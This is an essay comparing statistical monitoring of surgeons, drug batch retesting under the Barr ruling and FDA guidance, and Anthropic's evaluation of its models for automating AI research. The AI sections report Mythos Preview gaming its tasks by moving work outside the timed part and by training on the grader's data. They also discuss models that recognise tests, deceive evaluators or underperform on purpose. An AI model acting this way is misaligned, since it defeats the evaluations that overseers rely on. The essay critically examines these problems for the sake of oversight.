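The surgeon in London examined his own results. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the early 1990s, but outside action came only in 1998, followed by a public inquiry. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, murdered at least 215 of his patients before police arrested him in 1998. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) asked in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* when routine monitoring could have detected each problem.

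Their test was similar to de Leval's but took account of how likely each patient was to die anyway. They ran it on past records of three groups of patients: infants under one year old who had heart surgery at Bristol between 1984 and 1995, Shipman's patients aged 65 or over between 1979 and 1997, and adults who had heart surgery performed by a team in London. The London surgeons served as a comparison, and the test found nothing unusual in their records.

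A chart could have signalled a problem at Bristol after publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a national collection of surgical results. Such a chart needs an expected death rate, and the hospital's own records did not show the rate for the rest of the country. Mohammed and colleagues reach a similar date with Shewhart charts that compare twelve hospitals. Bristol's mortality was within the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and above them only in 1991–95. They also write that such charts could have justified action in 1987, but the hospital with unusually high mortality in their chart for that period was a different one.

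Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, noticed too. According to the BRI Inquiry, by early 1993 he had collected his own figures suggesting that two types of operation had higher death rates at Bristol than elsewhere. The numbers were small, and he and a colleague had to withdraw a claim about another operation after someone pointed out an error in the data. Informal evidence like this is easy to dismiss, and a chart with a limit that everyone had agreed on beforehand would have made that harder.

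A chart would have raised the alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors chosen for comparison. The twelve-year gap is a warning to anyone designing such a chart, because these choices mattered far more than the choice of statistical test. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes Shipman as "theoretically detectable" at the end of 1985, but nobody could have run the test because death rates for individual family doctors were not available.

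A team at Imperial College London tested the idea of monitoring every doctor by running CUSUM charts on data from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 family doctors. Twelve crossed the alarm limit, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same rate, charts for all of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 320. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts to decide where to look first, and investigating cautiously after each signal.

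The number of false alarms grows with the number of charts. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the English health regulator monitored more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths. If each had an upper three-sigma limit, chance would produce about 270 false alarms every time all the charts gained a point. The paper also describes HealthGrades, an American company that marks hospitals as good or bad if they fall outside the central 90% of expected results. Each group contains 10% to 15% of hospitals. Chance would put 5% in each even if all hospitals were equally good, so a third to a half of the marked hospitals are probably there by luck.

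### Adjusting for each patient's risk

A surgeon who takes the hardest cases will lose more patients than a colleague who takes easy ones. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adjusts Page's chart for this difference in risk.

For each patient, a statistical model first estimates the probability of death, p, from facts known before the operation, such as age and kidney function. The odds of death are p/(1 − p). The chart tests whether those odds have been multiplied by some ratio R, and R = 2 means it looks for a doubling. If the odds have been multiplied by R, the probability of death becomes Rp/(1 − p + Rp). As in Page's chart, the score for each outcome is the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before:

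- If the patient dies, add log(R/(1 − p + Rp)), which is positive when R is greater than 1.
- If the patient survives, add log(1/(1 − p + Rp)), which is negative.

The sum again returns to zero whenever it would go below it.

With R = 2, the death of a patient whose risk was 2.5% adds 0.67, while that patient's survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a risk of about 54%, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43. An unexpected death therefore counts for more than an expected one, and a surgeon gets more credit for saving someone who was likely to die. If the model is right about the low-risk patients, their scores average about −0.007 per operation. If their odds of death have doubled, the average is about +0.009, and the sum starts to rise.

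Steiner and colleagues tested the chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They used the first two years to fit the risk model and the remaining five to simulate live monitoring. Estimated risks of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. With an alarm limit of 4.5, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or roughly once in nine years at this centre. If the odds of death doubled, it would signal after 215 patients on average. A simpler chart that adds up actual minus predicted deaths, set to the same false alarm rate, would take 485.

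Two signals disappeared after risk adjustment. An unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainee surgeons were doing unusually well, with a death rate of only 2.5%. But trainees received the easier cases, and when an operation went badly, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. Another unadjusted chart signalled near the end of 1994 that one experienced surgeon was doing badly.

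The method depends on honest and complete estimates of risk. Steiner and colleagues point out that some factors, such as how difficult the patient's arteries are to operate on, are matters of judgement. If surgeons make those judgements, they can raise the predicted risk, knowingly or not, until they always seem to do better than expected. Steiner and colleagues therefore left such factors out of the model and recommended that an independent clinician examine the deaths behind each alarm. A chart of release decisions would have the same problem if the people whose standard might be drifting also rated how serious each finding was.

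### When the baseline follows the drift

An old baseline can become misleading. Death rates after open heart surgery on children in England fell from 12% in the early 1990s to 4% about a decade later, so a surgeon who still lost 10% of patients would have looked good by the older standard. *Performance monitoring of the arterial switch operation: a moving target* (Jensen, Ntsinjana and colleagues, 2015) revisits de Leval's operation at the same hospital twenty years later. Refitting the risk model to recent results updates the baseline, but if performance has been getting worse, it also builds the worse results into that baseline.

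Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations a year on patients who all have the same risk, and its death rate has been 5%. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 10%. The table shows how much each year's scores would add to the sum on average, before any reset, for two charts designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. One chart keeps the original 5% baseline, while the other updates its baseline each year to the previous year's death rate.

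| Year | Actual death rate | Baseline fixed at 5% | Baseline refitted each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | −7.2 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 7% | −0.3 | −9.7 |
| 3 | 8% | +6.7 | −12.2 |
| 4 | 9% | +13.6 | −14.6 |
| 5 | 10% | +20.5 | −16.9 |

With an alarm limit of 4.5, the fixed chart would probably signal in the third year, or earlier by chance. On the refitted chart the sum keeps falling back to zero, although the death rate has doubled. With R = 2 and a baseline death rate of p, the sum climbs on average only if the actual death rate is above log(1 + p)/log 2, which is about 7% for a baseline of 5% and about 12.4% for a baseline of 9%. Each refit raises the rate needed to set off an alarm, so a slow enough deterioration never reaches it. NASA's "within experience base" standard loosened in a similar way.

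Steiner and colleagues acknowledge this danger in an earlier method that kept updating its estimate of good performance. Updating corrects a poor initial estimate, but it can let small, gradual changes go undetected. They still recommend a new estimate after a chart signals an improvement, because a chart whose expected death rate is too high would be slow to detect a later decline in performance. That update makes the standard stricter, so it is less dangerous than one that loosens it.

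Software engineers who monitor AI models often use a moving baseline by default. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) note that factory charts usually compare new results with a target or with data from a period when the process was stable. In research on drift in deployed models, the same CUSUM formula usually compares new results with the average of all observations so far. This is convenient when nobody knows the right baseline, but a gradual change will pull the average along with it.

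A fixed baseline can also mislead if it comes from a single lucky or unlucky year. In the English campaign against MRSA, a bacterial infection that resists common antibiotics, the government set each hospital trust's targets from its number of cases in one year. The Taunton and Somerset trust had 37 cases one year and then 23 in the year that became its baseline. In the next three years it had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target each time, although these counts were close to the one before its lucky year. An unlucky baseline year would have hidden a real rise in cases. The 2012 paper by Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommends averaging several years or using a statistical correction for chance.

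A hospital can avoid most of these problems by running two charts, one with the original baseline and one with the updated model. If only the original chart signals, the hospital has to explain in writing what changed and why the new level is acceptable. There may be a good reason, such as a referral clinic now sending sicker patients.

### Charts for medical AI

Hospitals now use AI models to read scans and predict which patients will become ill, and several research groups have adapted CUSUM charts to monitor these models. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tested a chart on an AI model that looks for cancer in mammograms. The team included researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The chart tracked specificity, the share of cancer-free patients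 whom the model correctly clears.

The model received 100 cancer-free exams a day. After 60 days, the images were put through a filter that removes visual noise, as a clinic might do after changing its equipment. Specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876, or about 1.5 times its day-to-day standard deviation. Over 1,000 repetitions, a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 took an average of about three days to detect the change and gave a false alarm every 285 days on average. Raising h to 5 increased the average delay to about four days and the average time between false alarms to 990 days.

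The change they detected was an improvement in specificity, but this does not mean the filter made the model better, because a model that clears more healthy patients may also miss more cancers. A test on cancer-free exams could not detect this. The researchers chose specificity because the dataset contained too few cancers to monitor how often the model missed them. The change was also sudden, which makes it easier to find than slow drift. Prathapan and colleagues add that a clinic would need a period of stable performance to establish the baseline, and a newly installed model has not yet had one.

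Franck and colleagues monitor calibration, which is whether a model's stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a well-calibrated model gives many cases a 20% chance, about 20% of them should turn out positive. Their chart generalises Steiner's chart for surgeons, which is designed to detect predicted odds that are all off by the same factor. The newer chart can also detect predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. Its alarm limit adjusts to the cases that arrive, so the chance of a false alarm stays the same when the mix of risks changes.

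Franck and colleagues tested the chart on small pictures of vehicles and animals, not on medical images. They trained a model to tell the two apart but left out all aeroplanes and birds. The chart gave no alarm over 8,000 familiar pictures and signalled after 47 of the new kind, but two of the four versions they tried never signalled because they were set up to detect the wrong type of error. The change to new pictures was also abrupt, and they expect a longer delay if new pictures were mixed in with familiar ones. They advise against simply recalibrating the model after an alarm, since it is usually important to find out why the predictions stopped matching the results.

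*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines how doctors' responses to a model's predictions make the model harder to monitor. Performativity means that a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. When a model warns that a patient is likely to develop septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors may give antibiotics and prevent it, which makes the model seem wrong. Monitoring only untreated patients doesn't fully solve the problem, because most of them had low predicted risks, and doctors treat more or fewer patients as their trust in the model changes.

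Feng and colleagues check whether outcomes change over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. This works if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on the prediction, or if any bias in who goes untreated stays constant. The first condition could fail if doctors also consider how unwell a patient looks, though the method can account for other factors if the hospital records them.

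The charts in all these studies monitor the model. Feng and colleagues treat changes in doctors' trust as a source of error to remove, and none of the charts track whether doctors have begun to accept predictions they would once have questioned. A hospital could measure that with anchor cases, by showing its doctors the same set of past predictions each year and plotting how many they accept.

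## Failed tests in drug manufacturing and the rule against retesting until a pass

Drug companies test samples from each batch before selling it, and US regulations require them to reject a finished product that fails its specifications, which are the limits on its strength, purity and other qualities. A laboratory can easily repeat a failed test. The company may have a good reason to do so, because analysts make mistakes and instruments malfunction, but it also has a financial reason, since a better result could save the batch. Courts and regulators have had to work out how to let companies correct testing errors without letting them retest until a batch passes.

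### United States v. Barr Laboratories

FDA inspectors criticised Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, in 1989, 1991 and 1992, before the government sued the company. According to the federal district court in New Jersey, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), Barr used to discard failing results when a retest passed, with little investigation. By the time of the hearings it had a stricter procedure for chemical tests. Analysts first looked for a laboratory error. If they found none, two colleagues each retested the same sample. When both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits.

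The government argued that a batch fails if a single result is outside the limits and the company cannot invalidate it, even if the result came from one tablet in a million. Barr argued that a batch has not failed until further tests confirm the bad result. Judge Wolin called the government's position "extreme", but he rejected most of Barr's methods.

He required companies to investigate every failing result, and document the investigation, before deciding to retest. If the investigation found no laboratory error, two passes out of three were not enough to release the batch. He left the number of retests to scientific judgement, but companies had to set a stopping point in advance. An FDA inspector had testified that three passes in four tests, or five in six, would be too few, while seven in eight might be enough.

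Averaging can hide a failure. If a drug must contain 90% to 110% of its stated strength, results of 89%, 89% and 92% average 90%, which passes even though two of the three tests failed. Judge Wolin held that a company could not rely on such an average without explaining the individual results.

Barr also used outlier tests, which are statistical procedures for identifying results far from the rest. Judge Wolin allowed them for tests that use living microorganisms, which give widely varying results, but not for chemical tests, which are more precise. The US Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, allowed outlier tests for biological methods and did not mention chemical ones. He treated that omission as a ban, which was a weak part of his reasoning. A better argument for his ruling on chemical tests is that an outlier test shows only that a result is unusual, not that anyone made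 a mistake.

One batch of aspirin with codeine shows why later passes don't always cancel a failure. Barr tested ten tablets, and one contained only 64.8% of the stated codeine, below the 75% minimum for each tablet. The company tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. Judge Wolin ordered a recall. The test was meant to check whether tablets differed from one another, so one weak tablet and fifty good ones could all be accurate results.

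Barr pointed out that other companies used similar retesting procedures, but Judge Wolin replied that common practice must itself be reasonable. Otherwise a whole industry could loosen its standard together without anyone breaching it. He was also unimpressed by Barr's control charts. Barr's statistician had plotted the average result for each batch without reviewing the underlying data, so the average could hide a failing result.

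The court stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until the company showed it could make them reliably. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, later blamed "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response for turning a minor quality control problem into a major one. But the magazine also said that the most significant abuse of statistics in the field was repeating a test until one result passed.

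### What a pass is worth after several tries

Suppose a batch is so poor that it has only a 30% chance of passing each test. The chance that it fails five tests in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it has about an 83% chance of passing at least once. If it had to pass all five, the chance would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one pass | Chance that every test passes |
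|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97% | less than 0.001% |

By the same calculation, a buyer learns little from a reported pass if the company can keep retesting. Suppose half of all batches are poor and half are good, and a good batch has a 95% chance of passing any one test. A batch that passes a single test has a 76% chance of being good. If the company runs up to five tests and reports only the pass, that chance falls to 55%, barely above the 50% the buyer started with.

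These figures assume that the results are independent. A badly calibrated instrument would make repeated tests agree, so extra tests would add less information, whether they passed or failed.

Barr's written procedure was much less lenient than unlimited retesting. The poor batch would pass its first test 30% of the time and, if it failed, would pass both retests 9% of the time, giving it about a 36% chance of release overall. Retesting would help a borderline batch more, raising the chance of release to 62.5% for a batch with a 50% chance of passing each test. Requiring seven passes after a failure would almost eliminate these gains, but a good batch that failed once by bad luck would then have only a 70% chance of release.

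### How the FDA wants companies to handle a failing result

In Pink Sheet's *QC LAB DATA MUST BE KEPT AND INVESTIGATIONS DOCUMENTED*, an FDA official describes poor responses to failing results, like Barr's, as a common theme in the agency's recent major enforcement actions. The agency added parts of the Barr ruling to its guide for inspectors, and in 2006 it published separate guidance for companies. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the changes in the current version of that guidance as minor edits, with clarifications about outliers and averages.

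That version, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), applies mainly to chemical tests. Its recommendations are not binding, though they are based on regulations that are. The investigation begins in the laboratory, where the analyst keeps the tested material and tells a supervisor. The supervisor, without assuming a cause, reviews the method with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and chemicals. If there is clear evidence of an error, the laboratory invalidates the result and replaces it with a retest, but keeps the original data on file. Such errors should be rare, and finding them often suggests another problem that the laboratory needs to fix.

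If the laboratory finds no clear error, the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, leads a full investigation. It reviews how the company made the batch and checks whether the problem has occurred before or could affect other batches. The company has to investigate even if it has already rejected the batch.

The investigation may include retests, preferably by a second analyst at least as experienced as the original one. A written procedure must set the maximum number of retests in advance, and the company should not change that number after seeing results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last permitted retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. The FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the failures without scientific justification. The company may take a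 new sample from the batch if there is evidence that the original sample did not represent the batch.

The quality unit then records its decision on the batch. It rejects the batch if the investigation confirms the failure. If the investigation neither confirms nor explains the failure, the quality unit must give the failing result full consideration but may still release the batch. In the FDA's example, a drug with a lower limit of 90.0% first tests at 89.5%, and seven retests then give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. Investigators find no laboratory error, and the manufacturing records and all other tests look normal. The quality unit might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong. But if a first result of 89% were followed by 90% and 91%, the retests would tend to confirm that the batch was weak, even though the average of the three is within the limits.

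The FDA's example has seven passes out of eight, the same ratio the inspector suggested in the Barr case. In *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, the statistician Torbeck concludes that this ratio "may be as good as any". The exact number probably matters less than choosing it before a test fails.

These rules still allow drift in inconclusive cases. An auditor could look for it by tracking the share of failing results that the company attributes to laboratory error and the share of inconclusive cases in which it releases the batch.

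### Concessions, deviation permits and use-as-is

Companies in other industries are often allowed to use a product that has definitely failed its specification. Quality engineers call this permission a concession if it is granted after the product is made. A deviation permit is granted before production starts and allows a departure from the specification, such as using a different grade of steel while the usual one is out of stock. The disposition "use as is" means that the company uses a faulty item without repair because someone with authority has judged it fit for its purpose. The other usual choices are to rework, repair or scrap the item.

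A concession or deviation permit should state which requirement it relaxes, by how much, for how many items and until what date. Suppose a bracket may be at most 10.10 millimetres wide, and a factory gets a concession to use 200 brackets that measure 10.12. To use more, it has to ask again and explain why the problem is still there. Without a limit on quantity or time, 10.12 becomes the maximum in practice, although the drawing still specifies 10.10. NASA's 1983 waiver for the booster joints had no limit on quantity or time.

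Counting concessions shows whether exceptions have become routine. If the factory grants one in January and nine in June for the same bracket, either its machines are getting worse or the original limit was too strict. If the limit was too strict, the factory should change it openly. The factory should also record how far each concession departs from the original limit, so that concessions for 10.12, 10.14 and 10.17 millimetres show up as a trend. A falling count doesn't always mean that production has improved, since a factory can also reduce the count by relaxing the limit.

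AI developers also have standing exceptions. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 system card that, for models that "do not push the frontier", it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This is sensible if the results would be very unlikely to change the risk assessment. But a standing exception has no expiry date, and outsiders can count its uses only if the company reports each one.

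### Testing many snapshots of an AI model

In 2025 the writer nostalgebraist raised an objection to Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4 that resembles the objection to retesting drugs until they pass. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at different points in training and test many of them. If they use the results to guide training and continue until a snapshot passes most of the tests, the model they release is certain to pass, so the pass is weak evidence about how the model will behave elsewhere.

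The released snapshot may have passed by luck, and it might fail similar tests that nobody had used to select it. Training may have taught it to behave well only in the situations the tests cover. In the worst case, the model is deceptive, recognises that it is being tested and behaves well so that the company will release it. nostalgebraist doubted that Opus 4 was such a model, but thought the published results would have looked much the same if it were.

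Retraining a model after a bad result changes the product, so it is closer to remixing a drug batch than to retesting it. Judge Wolin accepted occasional remixing, but thought that frequent remixing suggested a faulty process and cast doubt even on batches that had passed without it. The problem is worse for AI, because retraining can teach a model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

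Anthropic employees who had worked on the assessment replied that they had not trained the model hard against a fixed set of tests. They also gave less weight to tests that had influenced training, although they had not reserved any tests for the end. One argued that testing early snapshots made the evidence stronger, since a deceptive model would probably have shown signs of deception at some point. This is a good argument if such signs count against releasing the model, but it is much weaker if the developer responds to them with more training until they stop appearing.

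The best reply is that a low score is the reassuring result on tests of dangerous capabilities, so using the highest score makes it harder to rule out a danger. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic "compiled all scores achieved by any model snapshot" into its final capabilities assessment, and many of the results it published came from whichever snapshot scored highest. If each of five snapshots had a 30% chance of scoring below the limit, and the scores were independent, there would be a 0.24% chance that all five did. Snapshots from the same training run are usually similar, so the real figure would be between 0.24% and 30%.

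Using the highest score makes it harder to compare models. If snapshots differ only through random error, the highest of five scores will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of ten about 1.5. Scores on a chart could therefore rise because the company tested more snapshots, so the chart should also show how many it tested.

Readers also need to know which snapshot produced each score. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in its catastrophic-risk section on the final snapshot. A few pages later, it says several biology scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, because the final one tended to refuse the tasks. Using the earlier version was the cautious choice, but a drug inspector would object to the unclear record.

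Taking the highest score does not answer nostalgebraist's objection for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives users, refuses harmful requests or resists prompt injection. For these tests, the Opus 4.6 results come from the final snapshot unless Anthropic states otherwise. Reporting the worst behaviour from any snapshot would often be unfair, because later training may have fixed the problem. nostalgebraist suggested using some tests much less often to guide training, and ideally running them only once, after all other work is finished. If the model fails such a test and the developer retrains it, the next check needs new test cases.

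Even a fresh test is less useful if the model recognises it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Dangerous-capability tests have a related weakness, because if a model deliberately underperforms in every snapshot, even its highest score will be too low.

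## Anthropic's tests for automated AI research, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has not used a fixed standard to assess whether its models can automate AI research, which makes it harder to notice if its assessments become more lenient. A drug company, by contrast, tests each batch against the same written limits. From Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic never concluded that a model had crossed its threshold. Over those months it rewrote the threshold, stopped relying on its main tests, and turned first to a staff survey and then to its own experience of working with the models.

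Anthropic tracks models' ability to automate AI research because it could create a feedback loop, with AI speeding up the development of better AI until progress is too fast for the company's methods of assessing risk. A model that could do research alone could probably also do other long, unsupervised work, which would make any misaligned goals more dangerous.

### The thresholds before February 2026

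Anthropic described three capability levels in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The lowest was a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The next, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The highest, AI R&D-5, was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

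A model at AI R&D-4 needed strong protection against theft. Anthropic also had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. A model at AI R&D-5 needed security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing it.

### Tasks measured in expert hours

To test for AI R&D-4, Anthropic built a set of research tasks and estimated how long a human expert would need to reach certain scores. In the kernel task, a model rewrites a small, heavily used piece of machine-learning code to make it run faster. A fourfold speed-up corresponds to about one hour of expert work, 200-fold to eight hours, and 300-fold to forty. In the compiler task, the model gets a description of an unfamiliar programming language and some test cases, and must write a program that translates the language into code a computer can run. Passing 90% of the complex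 tests corresponds to forty hours of expert work.

The table combines scores from the cards for Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5. Higher is better for every measure except forecasting error.

| Task | Preset level | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up | 300× (40 hours) | 252× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold | 399× | 372× | 431× | 449× |
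| Compiler tests passed | 90% (40 hours) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% |
| Forecasting error | below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Speed-up in training a small language model | 4× (4 to 8 hours) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 50.7× | 69.6× | 68.5× |
| Control of a four-legged robot | 12 (4 hours) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Second set of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

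Opus 4.6's kernel score depended heavily on the test conditions, in this case the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored just below the level equivalent to a day's expert work, but with the experimental one it scored well above the level for a week's. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the score, a gain almost as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 on the standard scaffold.

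The scores are also noisy. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on the kernel, compiler and forecasting tasks, and Opus 5 missed a forecasting level that the three models before it in the table had passed. Anthropic ran each test thirty times for Opus 4.6 and usually reported the best result, which partly depends on luck.

Stronger models also found ways to cheat. In the training task, Mythos Preview moved all the real work into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the trials that failed its checks, and people reviewed the top scores by hand. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited how much text some models could take in at once. When it retested Opus 4.6, the model's forecasting error fell from 5.86 to 5.80. The difference was too small to matter in practice,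 but a larger one could have been mistaken for progress between models.

### The case against saturated tests

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the preset levels. Anthropic concluded that the tasks were "no longer useful as rule-out evidence" and said it was discontinuing them. The logic is sound, because a model could pass a forty-hour task and still be unable to choose a research problem or notice when an approach isn't working. The levels also stop at forty hours, so evaluators cannot tell from a kernel score of 449 whether a model could replace a week of work or a year of it.

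Anthropic had other evidence that the tasks overstated research ability. When it looked at how its engineers used Opus 4.6, it found that the model had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The model also solved an average of 21.2 of 45 hard software problems, just below Anthropic's threshold of 22.5 for the lowest level, the checkpoint. If the tests had measured a single ability, a model that passed most of the harder tests should also have passed this easier one.

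One passage in the Opus 4.6 card calls the first set of tasks "load-bearing", while others say that Anthropic does not use automated tests to rule out AI R&D-4. The first passage may be left over from an earlier card, since Anthropic had only recently changed its policy on the tasks.

Anthropic kept publishing some of the set's scores for comparison, including the compiler result, which was still below its forty-hour level for Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that the determination did not rely on the tasks at all, though it could have emphasized that failure as reassuring evidence. The card for Mythos 5.1 has no section on the tasks.

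When a rule-out test stops working, a developer can assume that the model has crossed the threshold until better evidence shows otherwise, or it can look for other reasons to think that it has not. Anthropic looked for other reasons when judging its models, but partly applied safeguards as if they had crossed the threshold. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that meeting its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". It therefore did most of what AI R&D-4 required without deciding that any model had reached that threshold.

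| Model | Threshold | Main evidence | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 2025 | Automate an entry-level researcher | Judgement, with some task levels already passed | Not crossed |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automate an entry-level researcher | Staff survey, 0 of 16 after follow-up | Not crossed, but "more tenuous" than before |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Replace all research staff, or roughly double the pace of progress | Daily use, plus a survey in which 1 of 18 said yes | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
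| Opus 5, July 2026 | As for Mythos Preview | Daily use, and no sign of a lasting AI-driven doubling | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | As for Mythos Preview | Well below human researchers, with acceleration in line with current trends | Risk still low |

### Sixteen people, then eighteen

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. They were to say yes if they thought this more than 50% likely. Eleven said it was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the five who said yes had given other answers inconsistent with that, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either had an easier or different threshold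 in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the final count of yes answers was 0 of 16.

The inconsistent answers were a good reason to ask again. But Anthropic describes no follow-up with the eleven people who said no, who could also have misunderstood the question. Rechecking only the yes answers can lower the number of yes answers but can't raise it. Drug companies create the same bias when they retest only the samples that fail.

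Zero out of sixteen is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 17% of all technical staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of sixteen would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The sample was not random either. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of the models, while this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic's reason for the change is fair: heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. But it also notes that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

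Nobody had set a limit for the survey beforehand. Anthropic wrote only that it would expect a model at AI R&D-4 to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its research areas. Five out of sixteen might not have counted as many, so Anthropic could have made the same determination without the follow-up. Readers could have checked this if Anthropic had written down a limit.

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed eighteen people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. The company suspected that these numbers would have fallen after a "clarifying dialogue", as the numbers for Opus 4.6 had, but it did not hold one this time.

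The published result rose from 0 of 16 for Opus 4.6 to 1 of 18 for Mythos Preview, but the first figure was recorded after a follow-up, and the second survey had none. Before the follow-up, 5 of the 16 people (31%) had given some kind of yes for Opus 4.6. The comparable figure for Mythos Preview is 5 of 18 (28%), if the person who said "already" is not also one of the four. The two surveys give no sign that opinion had changed.

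That is surprising, because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a much stronger model. It may still have lacked the same things as Opus 4.6, since staff complained about both models' taste, grasp of the organisation's priorities and ability to manage a week of loosely defined work. Alternatively, staff may have begun to expect more of an entry-level researcher as models took over the routine parts of the job. Anthropic could have distinguished between these explanations by giving both groups some of Opus 4.6's work as anchor cases.

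Their estimates of productivity did go up. The average reported gain was 152% for Opus 4.6, or about 2.5 times as much work done, and for Mythos Preview the average was about four times as much. The second figure is a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average of the same answers, so the method of averaging did not produce the increase, but a different group of respondents could have.

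### From one researcher to two years of progress

Anthropic adopted a new version of its whole policy in February 2026, and the card for Mythos Preview was the first to use it. A model now crosses the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, which Anthropic explains as roughly compressing two years of progress into one.

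This is much closer to the old AI R&D-5 than to AI R&D-4. A company could automate every entry-level research job without doubling its pace of progress, because the work would still depend on computing power and on senior people choosing what to try. Anthropic makes a similar argument, writing that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than twice as many researchers.

Anthropic now has a separate threshold for models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that could do serious damage if they had misaligned goals. It calls this threshold "similar in spirit" to AI R&D-4 and believes that several of its past models would meet it. It accepted that Mythos Preview did, and published a separate assessment of the risk. In effect, Anthropic split the old threshold into a part about misaligned models, which it concedes has been met, and a part about the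 speed of research, for which it set a higher bar.

The timing still looks awkward. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, and it replaced the threshold later the same month. But the replacement did little to help Anthropic avoid the consequences of crossing, because it already had the required security and was already writing the sabotage reports. Anthropic mainly avoided having to announce that a model had crossed the threshold.

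Opus 4.6 would get the same determination under either wording, but the new wording would have made a close decision easy. Half of the staff surveyed thought the model had at most doubled their own output, and Anthropic reasons that doubling individual output falls far short of doubling the company's progress.

Mythos Preview would probably have passed under the old wording too. Its survey still asked about entry-level researchers, and Anthropic read the answers as consistent with the model not being a replacement for one. But Anthropic would have been relying on a survey without a follow-up to judge a model considerably stronger than the one it had already found difficult to rule out.

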